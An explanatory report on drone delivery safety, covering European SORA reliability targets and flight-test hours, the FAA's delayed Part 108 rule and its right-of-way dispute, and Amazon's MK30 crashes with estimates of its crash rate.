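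Safeguards like these can change the approval process. A three-metre drone over a suburb of up to 5,000 people per square kilometre starts with a ground score of 6, which means level V and a type certificate. If most people below are indoors and the drone wouldn't break through a roof, the score drops to 5. A parachute can lower it to 4, which means level III if the air grade is a or b. The national authority may then accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements. Matternet took more than four years to get its American type certificate, so companies have a strong incentive to fit a parachute and qualify for level III.

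### Proving the rate by flying

Designers can also show reliability by flying a long test without a failure, as they do for the FAA. Unlike the FAA, European regulators publish how many hours the test takes. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) sets a nominal 3,000 flight hours for level III. The UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology* gives 30 failure-free hours for level I, 300 for level II, 3,000 for level III and 30,000 for level IV.

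By the 3/n rule, completing a test of each length without a loss of control shows, with 95% confidence, that the loss-of-control rate is no higher than that level's limit. Ten aircraft flying ten hours a day would finish the level III test in a month and the level IV test in ten months. By the same rule, level V would take 300,000 hours, or about eight years with the same ten aircraft, and the UK CAA considers the method infeasible above that level.

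The British guidance also lets operators move up from one level to the next, which eases the circular problem that every new fleet faces. In the UK CAA example, an operator starts at level II, over areas of up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, it may move to level III, over up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. If its flights meet the death target throughout those 3,000 hours, the expected number of deaths is at most 0.003, so the public faces little risk while the operator gathers evidence.

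The evidence carries over only if the rest of the operation stays the same and the denser area brings no new hazards. The second condition is hard to establish with flight hours alone. A suburb may have more radio interference, cranes and overhead wires than the farmland where the drone logged its hours, and the operator has to address each new hazard through separate tests or analysis.

After a loss of control during the test, the designer must find the root cause and work out whether the earlier hours still count. Regulators may accept combined hours from several operators if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent. The UK CAA warns that flight hours can't accurately measure the reliability of some software, which needs its own analysis.

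The flight-test route was clearer in some parts of Europe than in others. In a notice in sUAS News' *Means of compliance for the design of UAS operated in SAIL III* (2024), EASA told level III applicants who wanted to rely on flight tests to ask their national authority for guidance.

At levels V and VI, engineers have to analyse the system, much as they do for airliners. EASA assumes that technical failures cause 10% of losses of control and that a drone has ten possible catastrophic failures. At level VI, where the limit is one loss of control per million hours, technical failures may therefore cause only one per 10 million hours, and each catastrophic failure may occur only once per 100 million hours. At level V, each may occur once per 10 million hours.

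The 10% share is the weakest part of this calculation. EASA acknowledged that technical failures may cause a larger share of losses in highly automated drones, whose pilots do less, but said it had no data to support a different figure. It kept 10% as the cautious choice and promised to review the numbers once it had more accident data. If the true share were 50%, a drone could have five times as many technical failures and still meet the overall limit.

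### Do drones fly away as often as SORA assumes?

In step 8 the operator considers a flyaway, in which the drone escapes its planned area and comes down somewhere else. The area at risk extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, but at least 5 kilometres and at most 35. An operator near a dense city may need a stronger safeguard against escape, and authorities commonly accept a flight termination system, which forcibly ends the flight.

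Franken, Metz and Zuidhof (2025) argue in *Probability of a UAS Flyaway* that the assumptions behind this step are about a hundred times too pessimistic. For the weakest grade of containment, JARUS assumes that a drone leaves its planned area once every 1,000 hours and that the termination mechanism fails one time in ten, which gives one flyaway per 10,000 hours. The white paper reports one flyaway in 1,411,183 hours. (It prints this as 1.4 per million hours, but the division gives 0.7.) In DJI's own figures, drones leave the planned area an average of 1.75 times per 100,000 hours. The rate JARUS assumes is about 57 times higher.

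The paper comes from DCRO, the Dutch trade association for professional drone operators, whose members would save money if regulators relaxed the rule. The flight hours come from 37 of its members and four large foreign operators. DJI also has a stake because it sells many of the drones involved. The association estimated the hours by counting flights and assuming each lasted 20 minutes. Franken and colleagues list the possible objections themselves, including that operators have a reason to under-report.

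Chance can't explain a gap this large. With one flyaway in 1.41 million hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one per 300,000 hours, a thirtieth of what JARUS assumes. If the JARUS figure were right for these operators, they would have had about 141 flyaways and reported only one. They likely left some flyaways out of their reports, but they probably didn't leave out 140.

A better reply is that these flights may not be representative of delivery. Judging by their names, many of the members seem to do filming, surveying and inspection. Franken and colleagues write that all the members had numerous losses of control, which trained pilots kept from becoming flyaways. The low rate may therefore be due as much to the pilots as to the drones, and a delivery pilot who oversees 20 aircraft far out of sight can't step in as easily.

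The paper suggests that flight termination systems malfunction more often than drones fly away, but it gives no failure rate for them. If a system wrongly ended one flight every 50,000 hours, it would cause 20 crashes per million hours and prevent about one flyaway. Regulators should ask for the failure rate before they require these systems.

SORA also eases its containment rules for operators who can show a better record and so reach a higher assurance level. For a three-metre drone next to a city of up to 50,000 people per square kilometre, where roofs shelter most residents, an operator needs medium containment at level II but only low containment at level III. Reaching level III takes time and money, even for an operator whose drones were safe all along.

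Franken and colleagues wrote that no national aviation authority had published comparable statistics, and they asked for mandatory reporting with common definitions. The association had already used its members' records in 2016 to persuade Dutch regulators to cut the minimum distance from major highways from 150 metres to 25.

### Harm that adds up over many flights

A limit per flight hour does not cap the number of hours flown. Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh of Delft University of Technology reviewed European and American drone rules in *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations* (2020) and found that none considered how risk accumulates over many flights a year. They examined SORA 2.0, but the criticism also applies to version 2.5, which still states its targets per flight hour.

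Zipline's planned Arizona fleet would fly about 19,500 hours a day, or about 7.1 million hours a year. If it only just met the European target, it would kill about seven people a year. At 70 miles per hour, one death per million hours is one per 70 million miles, which is worse than the one per 120 million miles that Zipline gives for American driving. The driving figure includes people inside the cars, so the death rate for bystanders alone is lower. Zipline's drones may well be far safer than the target requires.

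Jiang and colleagues propose to measure the yearly toll in two ways. Collective risk is the expected number of third-party deaths in an area per year, which is the sum over all flights. Individual risk is the chance that an unprotected person who stays permanently at one spot dies from a crash within a year. If flight *i* has a chance rᵢ of killing that person, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_N)

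When each chance is tiny, this is almost the same as adding them. The Netherlands already applies such a limit, one in a million per year, to populated areas around airports, transport routes and hazardous installations.

The suburban drone from the worked example loses control once every 10,000 hours, which by our arithmetic just meets the death target. If these drones fly along the same corridor at about 67 miles per hour, and their crashes scatter evenly over a strip 50 metres wide, each flight has about a 1.9 in 10 billion chance of hitting a particular 10-square-metre spot. With 400 flights a day, or 146,000 a year, the yearly chance is about 27 in a million, which is 27 times the Dutch limit. Someone who spent only an hour a day outdoors there, and was safe indoors, would face a risk of about 1.1 in a million, close to the limit.

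One defence of the per-hour target is that total risk also grows with flight hours in crewed aviation, and we accept this because people benefit more when they fly more. Drone deliveries may also prevent deaths by replacing car trips. Both arguments have some force for society as a whole, but they do little to justify the risk to a family whose garden lies under the corridor, since third parties by definition gain nothing from the flight.

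Regulators could keep the per-hour target and add a yearly limit for each place, as the Dutch do around airports. But SORA assesses one operation at a time, so if three companies fly over the same street, each can meet its own limit while none of their applications covers the total risk. Someone, most likely the national authority, would have to add it up. The current version of SORA also leaves collisions between drones to a future revision. That risk grows faster than traffic, since doubling the number of drones roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide.

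### How long approvals take

There is little public evidence on approval times. Europe seems to have nothing like ASSURE's 23-month record of American applicants, so we can't say how much SORA has delayed delivery companies. *On SORA for High-Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations* (2023) describes how researchers used the method themselves, identifies problems in the workflow and proposes automating most of the steps. EASA has since built an online tool for working out the requirements, but operators still have to gather the evidence.

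The workload varies a lot with the assurance level. For flights within the pilot's sight at levels I and II, EASA lets authorities approve an operation after checking a table of claims, without seeing the evidence. At level IV and above, EASA must also verify the drone's design. EASA advises applicants to agree on the level with their authority before they collect evidence, since a late change can mean redoing much of the work.

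JARUS circulated a draft of version 2.5 of the method among its members in October 2021 and published the final text in May 2024. EASA's edition is dated September 2025. Operators could legally use version 2.0 in the meantime, but companies planning around the new rules had to wait almost four years for them.

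## The US rule for flights beyond the operator's sight

The FAA began work in 2021 on Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, and had not finalized it by 8 December 2026. The rule would replace most of the waivers and exemptions that delivery companies fly under. More than half of the public comments on it discussed whether a drone or a crewed aircraft must give way when the two meet, which reliability tests cannot settle.

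### The sight limit of 2016

Aviation rules require every pilot to look out for other aircraft and avoid them. A drone has no pilot on board, so Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rule for drones under 55 pounds, gave the job to the person on the ground, who has to keep the drone in sight, generally below 400 feet, and move it out of the way of any other aircraft. The FAA advisory committee report *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2022) points out that Part 107 set no requirements for a drone's design or manufacture.

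The sight limit makes delivery uneconomic. An operator can station observers along the route or follow the drone in a chase plane, but both are expensive. If an observer can see a small drone for a mile in each direction, a ten-mile route needs five observers to deliver a parcel that one driver could carry.

Operators therefore relied on waivers and exemptions. According to DroneXL (2025), public safety agencies could fly under a certificate of waiver or authorisation, delivery companies under Part 135 (the rules for small air carriers), and operators of drones over 55 pounds under a separate exemption law. FAA staff often had to refer decisions to their superiors because existing policy didn't cover the requests. The FAA committee found the outcomes slow and inconsistent.

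### The committee's request for a number

The FAA convened the committee in June 2021. It had more than 90 participants, including Amazon and Wing, and made 70 recommendations, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The committee reported in March 2022 that drones had "currently no established UA safety targets" (UA means uncrewed aircraft), so companies were unsure what standard they had to meet.

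The committee asked the FAA to set separate limits on deaths in mid-air collisions and deaths on the ground. Both would match the rates in general aviation, which covers private flying and most other flying outside the airlines. The committee reasoned that because the public already accepts those risks, a new way of doing the same jobs should be at least as safe. Europe's target for deaths on the ground is based on much the same reasoning.

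Some members wanted the limit to vary with the type of operation, but the majority preferred one pair of numbers for all operations. Operators could show they met these limits by calculation, by qualitative evidence such as following industry best practice, or by both. The qualitative option would have weakened the limits, because an operator can follow good practice without ever measuring a failure rate.

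The committee's chairs also cited the industry's record of no deaths and one serious injury. They described the amount of flying only as "many flights", which isn't enough to calculate a rate.

### Three missed deadlines

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the agency four months to propose a rule and 16 months after publishing the proposal to finalize it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed the first deadline, in September 2024. In June 2025 an executive order required it to publish a final rule within 240 days, or by early 2026. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late.

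On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days to take comments on the right-of-way dispute and the equipment involved. On 10 July it sent the final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major federal rules. The FAA missed Congress's second deadline, 7 December, as it had missed the first. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under review the next morning.

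The right-of-way dispute explains only some of the delay. The longest gap, 41 months, was between the committee's report and the proposal, before the public had anything to comment on. The FAA had not yet proposed a standard during that time, so the gap was not caused by drones failing to meet one.

### Permits, certificates and declarations

The proposal would give operators two kinds of approval. The table combines the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* with summaries by the law firm Pillsbury and the trade publication Supply Chain Dive.

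| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Smaller, lower-risk operations | Larger or higher-risk operations |
| Delivery fleet | Up to 100 drones | Larger fleets |
| Delivery drone's weight | Up to 55 pounds | Heavier drones |
| Population below | Density categories 1 to 3, which include suburbs | Categories 4 and 5 as well |
| FAA's role | Quick approval and light oversight | Full review and closer oversight |

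Certificate holders would also need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and reducing risks. Category 1 covers the least populated land and Category 5 the densest city centres. Neither approval would allow flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts.

Aircraft under the rule could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) gives the top speed as 87 knots. An aircraft at both limits would have about 440,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, a little over half the 800,000 cap the committee had recommended. A 55-pound delivery drone at the same speed would have about 18,000.

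The fleet limit also caps how much each company can fly, which Europe's target per flight hour does not. A hundred drones flying ten hours a day would fly 365,000 hours a year. If they just met the European target, they would kill someone about once every three years. Several companies could still serve the same suburb, so the limit does not cap the total flying there.

Zipline's Arizona plan would not qualify for a permit. Its aircraft is too heavy, and the planned fleet would fly about eight times as many hours as 100 drones could by flying around the clock.

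**Testing.** The FAA would no longer require a type certificate or any other traditional approval of the aircraft. Manufacturers would test their drones against standards written by industry bodies and accepted by the FAA, then submit a declaration of compliance. They would also set the drone's limits for speed, weather and range, and operators would have to stay within them.

Neither the FAA's fact sheet nor Pillsbury's summary contains a failure rate, a target level of safety or a minimum number of test hours. Such numbers could still enter through the industry standards, so whoever writes those standards may in effect decide how often a delivery drone is allowed to crash. In its comments, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) warned that some of the standards did not exist yet and asked the FAA to take a larger part in writing them.

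Part 107 holds the individual pilot responsible, while Part 108 would hold the company responsible. A company with a certificate would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and flight coordinators to watch the flights and step in when necessary. Neither role would require an FAA pilot certificate, but people in both would undergo security checks. The fact sheet gives no limit on how many drones one person may supervise, and the FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones at once case by case.

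Operators would report each drone's flight hours, along with losses of control, unplanned landings, malfunctions that send a drone into an unauthorised area, and any damage above $500. The FAA could divide the failures by the hours to get a failure rate for every operator. Franken and colleagues asked European authorities to collect comparable records of this kind. If a permit holder flew 365,000 hours in a year without a loss of control, the FAA could be 95% confident that its rate was below about one per 120,000 hours. Provided that operators report honestly, the FAA could then base a limit on real flights instead of guessing one in advance.

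### Who gives way

Under the existing rules, the more manoeuvrable aircraft generally gives way, so almost everything yields to a balloon. The proposal would give a Part 108 drone the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless one of four exceptions applied:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, either through ADS-B Out, a transmitter that many aircraft already carry, or through an approved alternative.
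- It is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled zones around busier airports.
- It is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It is over a Category 5 area.

A crop-spraying plane flying over open farmland without a transmitter would therefore have to avoid a passing delivery drone. The FAA wrote in its notice reopening the comments, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), that more than half of about 3,100 comments had discussed this part of the proposal.

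The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents 300,000 people, argued in its comments that a drone that can stop and hover should yield to an aeroplane that can't, and that a machine with nobody aboard should not have priority over people (AOPA, 2025). The pilots' most important objection is that they often can't see a drone in time to avoid it. AOPA cited a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. In every case modelled, the pilot's chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50%, and for drones like those hobbyists fly it was under 10%. Most delivery drones are larger and easier to see, so 10% is probably too low for them.

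Other groups described how the rule would affect pilots in flight. The Experimental Aircraft Association told General Aviation News (2025) that a balloon may be unable to avoid a drone even with plenty of warning. VAI, which represents the helicopter industry, complained in *Part 108* that pilots would have to work through a complicated set of exceptions each time they met a drone, including ones based on how many people lived below. AOPA asked how a pilot would know the population category, which could change from one minute to the next.

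Transmitters would not solve every problem for the pilots. AOPA counted at least 17,000 American aircraft that cannot use ADS-B Out because they have no electrical system. The signal is also less reliable at low altitude, where terrain and buildings can block it. A small portable transmitter could help, but the FAA had not yet set a specification for one. In a January notice, the agency asked whether a suitable device was already available and, if not, how soon manufacturers could sell one.

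Pilots would also have trouble finding the drones electronically, because the proposal would prohibit drones from using ADS-B Out themselves. Pilots' groups called this a "one-way visibility gap", according to DLA Piper's (2025) October review of the comments.

Drone operators and their supporters base their arguments mainly on cost and practicality. A drone can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, but it needs cameras, radar or other sensors to detect one that doesn't. Some commenters called these sensors prohibitively expensive and said nobody had adequately proved their safety value. Others said the only workable solution was to require all low-flying aircraft to broadcast their positions. The FAA had considered requiring aircraft below 500 feet to do so using ADS-B Out, but decided against proposing it because of the cost to pilots.

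The FAA committee also argued that pilots' eyes offer less protection than people assume. It estimated that a pilot notices about 70% of the aircraft in view but can see only about a quarter of the surrounding airspace, and so detects and avoids about 17.5% of other aircraft. That figure is probably too low, because the committee assumed that traffic is equally likely to come from every direction, while a fast aircraft meets most of its traffic ahead. But if pilots are that bad at spotting aeroplanes, it makes little sense to make them responsible for spotting small drones.

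A rough calculation suggests that a sensor on the drone could prevent four in five collisions with aircraft that broadcast nothing. The committee's report uses an estimate that about one close encounter in 145 is on a collision course. Out of 1,000 close encounters between drones and these aircraft, about seven would end in a collision if nobody reacted. If pilots spot the drone in time in 10% of encounters, about six collisions remain. If the drone also has a sensor that works 80% of the time, independently of the pilot, only about one remains. The 145 comes from crewed aircraft, and a drone is a smaller target, so the real number of collisions may be lower, but the sensor would still prevent the same share of them.

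The operators' best reply is that close encounters are rare where few aircraft fly low, so an expensive sensor might prevent almost no collisions. AOPA denies that low airspace is empty, and points to emergency services, crop-spraying, power line inspection and seaplanes. The committee cited four collisions in 988 million flight hours, but that figure covers only collisions between planes flying on instruments and planes flying visually, in one class of airspace below 10,000 feet, so it is weak evidence about the risk over farmland at 300 feet.

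As CSIS argues, population density is a bad guide to this risk. It helps predict how many people a falling drone might hit, but a crop-spraying plane is more likely to fly over an empty field than over a city centre. CSIS recommends requiring sensors wherever a drone has a meaningful chance of meeting aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and encouraging more aircraft to carry transmitters. That seems better than either side's full demand, because sensors and transmitters each cover some of the other's failures.

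A collision target like the one the committee wanted would have given the FAA a way to apply that advice. An operator could count the low-flying traffic along a route and calculate whether its drones needed a sensor to meet the target. The FAA would first need better data on how many aircraft fly low without broadcasting, which the two sides dispute.

### What the wait cost delivery companies

Delivery grew quickly without the rule, as the totals for Walmart and Zipline show. The FAA also kept improving the older route. In December 2025 it published its *Draft Programmatic Environmental Assessment for Drone Package Delivery Operations*, a nationwide review of deliveries by companies flying under Part 135. Its final decision says that deliveries will continue under Part 135 until the agency has issued Part 108 and completed the tasks needed to apply the new rule.

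So the missing rule can't be the main limit on the largest companies today. It probably held them back more in earlier years, when each approval depended on staff with no settled policy to apply. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade group, the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, similarly argues that waivers and exemptions allowed new uses but made it hard to expand them. Small companies have presumably suffered most, because they have fewer lawyers and fewer deliveries to spread the cost of an application over.

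Under the proposed Part 108, operators would still need the FAA to approve the area where they fly, including its boundaries and the approximate number of daily flights. The agency is still studying some of the harder problems. In August 2026 it announced a second phase of its BEYOND trial programme, which will examine drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026).

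The new rule could slow some operators at first. Commenters complained that the proposal gave existing waiver holders no clear path to the new system. The proposal would also accept only drones made in the United States or in countries that have a suitable agreement with it, and no such agreements for drones exist yet. A company that already flies safely under a waiver could therefore find that its aircraft had no standard to meet or were made in an ineligible country. On the day the FAA missed its last deadline, AUVSI urged the government to publish the rule and include a transition for these operators.

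## Amazon's delivery drone: crashes, pauses and expansion

Amazon's drone service, Prime Air, grew from two sites in November 2024 to 11 in August 2026 without waiting for the FAA's new rule. Its drones also crashed several times in that period, and the longest stop that followed lasted about three months. (Prime Air is separate from Amazon's cargo jets. Fischer, Levy and Collins (2026) reported on one that ran off a runway in Miami in September 2026 and killed five people in a van.)

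### From the 2013 announcement to the MK30

Amazon built its drones in-house instead of hiring an aerospace company. The early ones looked like hobbyist drones, and even modest gusts could destabilize them, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Engineers went through dozens of designs. In 2021, a crash at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, set a field on fire. Another test drone, an MK27-2, was substantially damaged while landing there in November 2023, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993*.

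Amazon passed 100 customer deliveries in 2023, ten years after Bezos's announcement, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Regulators were slow too, but the drone would not have been ready for customers under any rules, because a modest gust could destabilize it.

The MK27 had enclosed propellers because Amazon meant it to land in people's gardens. Its successor, the MK30, has more exposed propellers and drops parcels from about 13 feet instead of landing. It carries up to five pounds as far as 7.5 miles and cruises at about 67 miles per hour. It weighs 78 pounds empty and at most 83 at take-off, according to DroneXL (2026), which used FAA filings. The FAA approved the MK30 in October 2024, according to Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*. Amazon began flying it for customers the next month, in College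 Station, Texas, and Tolleson, Arizona, under an exemption instead of a type certificate.

### Two drones that switched off their own motors

On 16 December 2024 an MK30 at Pendleton dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to land. At 217 feet it cut the power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later another MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Nobody was hurt, but a 78-pound object that falls 217 feet lands with nearly 17,000 foot-pounds of energy if we ignore air resistance.

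Amazon was testing a software update that day. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, found that the update had caused a wrong altitude reading, according to the copy of its finding in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The drones measure their height with lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses. When the lidar wrongly indicated that the drones were on the ground, the software shut down the motors, as it should after a landing.

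Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and that light rain was falling, but FLYING reported that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. In both accounts the software change created the fault, which is a good reason to restart a count of failure-free hours when the software changes.

The older MK27 guarded against this kind of error with squat switches, two metal prongs under the aircraft that pushed in when it touched the ground. The software accepted that the drone had landed only if two of the three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading at 217 feet would not have been enough. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. The company called Bloomberg's account misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches' function. A different sensor can bring its own faults, but the aircraft fell because of one wrong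 measurement, and Amazon later said it had begun using several sensor inputs to prevent that.

### The pause of early 2025

Amazon stopped its customer flights in Texas and Arizona in January 2025. Daleo's *Amazon Temporarily Pauses Drone Delivery Service* reports that the company told FLYING the crashes were not the "primary reason". Amazon mainly attributed the pause to a software upgrade. It had found that desert dust around Phoenix could, in rare cases, make the sensors report the wrong altitude. The cause differed from the one in Oregon, but the dangerous result was the same, so the two problems probably weren't as separate as Amazon suggested.

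The FAA approved the changes, including those to altitude sensing, on 12 March. Customer flights resumed in April, according to FLYING, so the pause lasted about three months.

During the pause, on 21 February, another Amazon MK30 crashed in a test of its "safe contingent landing", in which a drone that meets an unexpected obstacle, aircraft or fault abandons its mission and looks for a clear place to land. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the MK30 to make it descend. The MK30 hit the cart and stopped on the ground, then took off again without a command, swung from side to side and fell. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) attributes the crash to a failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

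Test crashes like these shouldn't count towards the crash rate for customer deliveries. Amazon says it designs the trials to push the aircraft to its limits, and faults that appear over an empty range don't affect customers.

### A crane, two cables and an apartment building

The collisions that followed happened where people live and work. On 1 October 2025 two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson. NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes the investigators' records, gives the times:

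| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from the rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | An MK30 hits it, about 1.25 miles from the depot |
| 09:58 | Another MK30 hits it |

Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so an obstacle that went up just after the morning scan could go unnoticed for about five hours. More frequent scans would shorten that gap but not eliminate it. The drone's own sensors should have detected what the scans missed, but they didn't, even in calm, clear daylight. The NTSB's factual record does not include a probable cause.

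The collisions were nine minutes apart, so Amazon could have prevented the second by grounding its other drones as soon as it lost the first. AOPA, the pilots' association, argued in its comments on the FAA's proposed rule that two crashes into the same obstacle pointed to a systemic problem.

Both drones' batteries caught fire. The NTSB's record lists no injuries, though Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, an automated summary of local reports, mentions one person treated for smoke inhalation. Amazon paused its Arizona flights the day after the crash and said they would resume the following day, according to Shepardson's (2025) Reuters report, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. Amazon's internal review found no fault in its systems, and the company added visual checks for moving obstructions. Days after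 flights resumed, another MK30 made an emergency landing on a Tolleson pavement.

On 18 November 2025, 13 days after the service opened in Waco, Texas, an MK30 drone clipped an overhead internet cable as it climbed from a customer's garden. It made a safe contingency landing with damaged propellers. Amazon reported the incident itself and paid for the cable's repair. In February 2026, another drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and dropped to the pavement with its propellers still turning. A resident described a burning smell and a few sparks, according to Newser's *Amazon Drone Delivers Itself Into the Side of a Building*. Amazon apologised and said it was investigating, but gave no cause.

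The crash in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, on 20 November 2026 closely resembled the one in Waco. An MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo, hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away and lost a propeller. It came down on a neighbour's garage or shed and tangled in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. The electricity company briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove the drone. Amazon said nobody was injured.

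In both places, the drone had just descended safely beside the cable. It either climbed by a different path or had already passed very close to the cable on the way down. Investigators have not published which.

Six MK30s came down in populated places between October 2025 and November 2026, and nobody was seriously hurt. Six events are too few to show that an MK30 coming down is harmless. They show only, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a serious injury is below about 39% each time.

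### Nearly 500 towns, and the noise

On 19 August 2026, Amazon announced that Prime Air would reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, six times as many as it then served. It named Chicago, Atlanta, Cleveland, Syracuse and Boise as the next metropolitan areas. The total includes every municipality within 7.5 miles of a depot, an area of about 175 square miles, so the fleet needed to serve them is smaller than readers might assume.

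Residents had objected most publicly in College Station. They called the drones "noisy" and "incessant" and compared them to chainsaws and leaf blowers. Amazon wanted to more than double its operations there, and the mayor, John Nichols, urged the FAA to refuse. Amazon closed the site in August 2025. In Michigan, some people living near the flights also considered them a nuisance (Amiri, 2026, *Amazon delivery drones take flight in Metro Detroit*). *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) also reported complaints about privacy and the number of flights.

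Amazon says that a drone in flight is about as loud as a window fan on low, and that a drop-off is quieter than an idling delivery truck and lasts about 30 seconds. It has also redesigned the propellers, which roughly halved the perceived noise. These claims describe one flight, but people near a depot hear many, however reliable the drones are. Amazon makes "thousands" of deliveries a day. Even at 2,000, spread evenly over 11 sites, each site would handle about 180 deliveries, or 360 departures and returns, which is one every two minutes over a 12-hour day.

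### What crash rate can the public record support?

There is no usable delivery count for the MK30's first year of service. FLYING reported in November 2025 that Amazon had given no update since passing 100 deliveries in 2023. Three MK30s had hit objects in the previous seven weeks, but we can't calculate a collision rate without the number of flights or hours flown.

Amazon said in August 2026 that it had delivered "hundreds of thousands" of packages by drone that year, which means somewhere between 200,000 and a million. DroneXL's September list of collisions includes only one from those months, in Richardson. That gives roughly one crash per 200,000 to one million deliveries.

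To compare this with aviation limits, we need to estimate the fleet's flight hours. A customer at the edge of the delivery area is just under seven minutes away at cruising speed. If the average round trip takes ten minutes in the air, the fleet flew between 33,000 and 167,000 hours and crashed once.

| Deliveries, January to mid-August 2026 | Flight hours | Hours per crash that the record supports at 95% confidence |
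|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 33,000 | 7,000 |
| 1 million | 167,000 | 35,000 |

The last column is much lower than the hours flown because having only one crash could easily be good luck. In the earlier example of a suburban drone without a parachute, our arithmetic gave a limit of one loss of control every 10,000 hours, and SORA's limit was one every 100,000. The MK30 may meet both limits, but these numbers aren't enough to confirm that it meets SORA's, and at the low end they aren't enough to confirm that it meets either.

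Adding the Huntington Woods crash barely changes the crash rate. SentiSense's *Amazon targets rollout of Prime Air drone deliveries*, a weak source because it is a machine-written summary, reports that Amazon expected to make one million drone deliveries in 2026. If it does so with no further crashes, the rate will be one crash per 500,000 deliveries.

The crash count is also uncertain, because it depends on what witnesses and reporters noticed. It leaves out safe contingent landings that attracted no attention. The FAA's durability test counts an emergency landing outside a designated area as a failure, so the MK30's failure rate by that definition could be much higher than its crash rate. Amazon could settle most of this by publishing its monthly flight hours, collisions and contingent landings. In September, DroneXL sent Amazon eight written questions, including how many MK30s it had in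 service, and Amazon's replies answered none of them.

The missing figures matter more as Amazon expands. It wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At the estimated crash rates, that would mean between 500 and 2,500 crashes a year. To keep to one crash a month, Amazon would need a rate of about one per 42 million deliveries, at least 40 times better than the most favorable estimate for 2026.

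### How Wing and Zipline compare

Amazon's main American rivals chose lighter aircraft. The figures in the table come from DroneXL.

| Drone | Empty weight | Largest parcel | Pounds of aircraft per pound of parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon MK30 | 78 lb | 5 lb | 16 |
| Zipline P2 | 55 lb | 8 lb | 7 |
| Wing | about 12 lb | 2.6 lb | 5 |

A Wing drone has less than a sixth of the energy of an MK30 falling from the same height. If its crashes were a sixth as likely to kill, Wing could crash six times as often and cause the same number of deaths. Comparing crash rates alone would therefore be unfair to Wing.

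Unlike the P2, the MK30 has no parachute. Amazon relies instead on redundancy, with six motors and duplicate flight controllers, and says no single failure can cause a loss of control. That helps when a motor fails, but hitting a crane may disable several parts at once. A parachute needs height to open, so it might have done little for a drone that hit a cable just above a garden. It might not have opened over Pendleton either, if its trigger software had used the same false altitude. It would probably have been most useful in Tolleson, where the drones were 150 to 200 feet up.

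A Zipline drone came down in a street in Greenville, Texas, in July 2026, and its parachute did open. That month the company claimed 135 million miles "without a safety incident". Zipline may not count a parachute landing as an incident, or the landing may have come after the announcement. A regulator comparing the two companies would want the same definition of an incident for both.

Amazon and Zipline both report no serious injuries, but Zipline has flown much farther. An MK30 delivery covers at most 15 miles round trip, so Amazon flew less than 15 million miles between January and mid-August 2026. At best, that rules out a serious injury rate above about one per five million miles. Zipline's 135 million miles rule out a rate above one per 45 million, though other drone models flew many of those miles.

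FLYING reports that Wing and Zipline had together made more than two million deliveries by November 2025, but it gives no separate total or crash count for Wing. These figures all come from the companies, which have a commercial interest in how they define a failure.

### Pausing and resuming without a limit

After the MK30's crashes, regulators and Amazon looked for a cause and either kept the service running or restarted it. The FAA has not published how many crashes would end the service.

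| Crash | Investigation | Customer flights stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Pendleton, December 2024 | NTSB | January to about April 2025, mainly because of dust, by Amazon's account |
| Tolleson, October 2025 | FAA and NTSB | About a day, in Arizona only |
| Waco, November 2025 | FAA; the NTSB called it a "non-action event" | Not reported |
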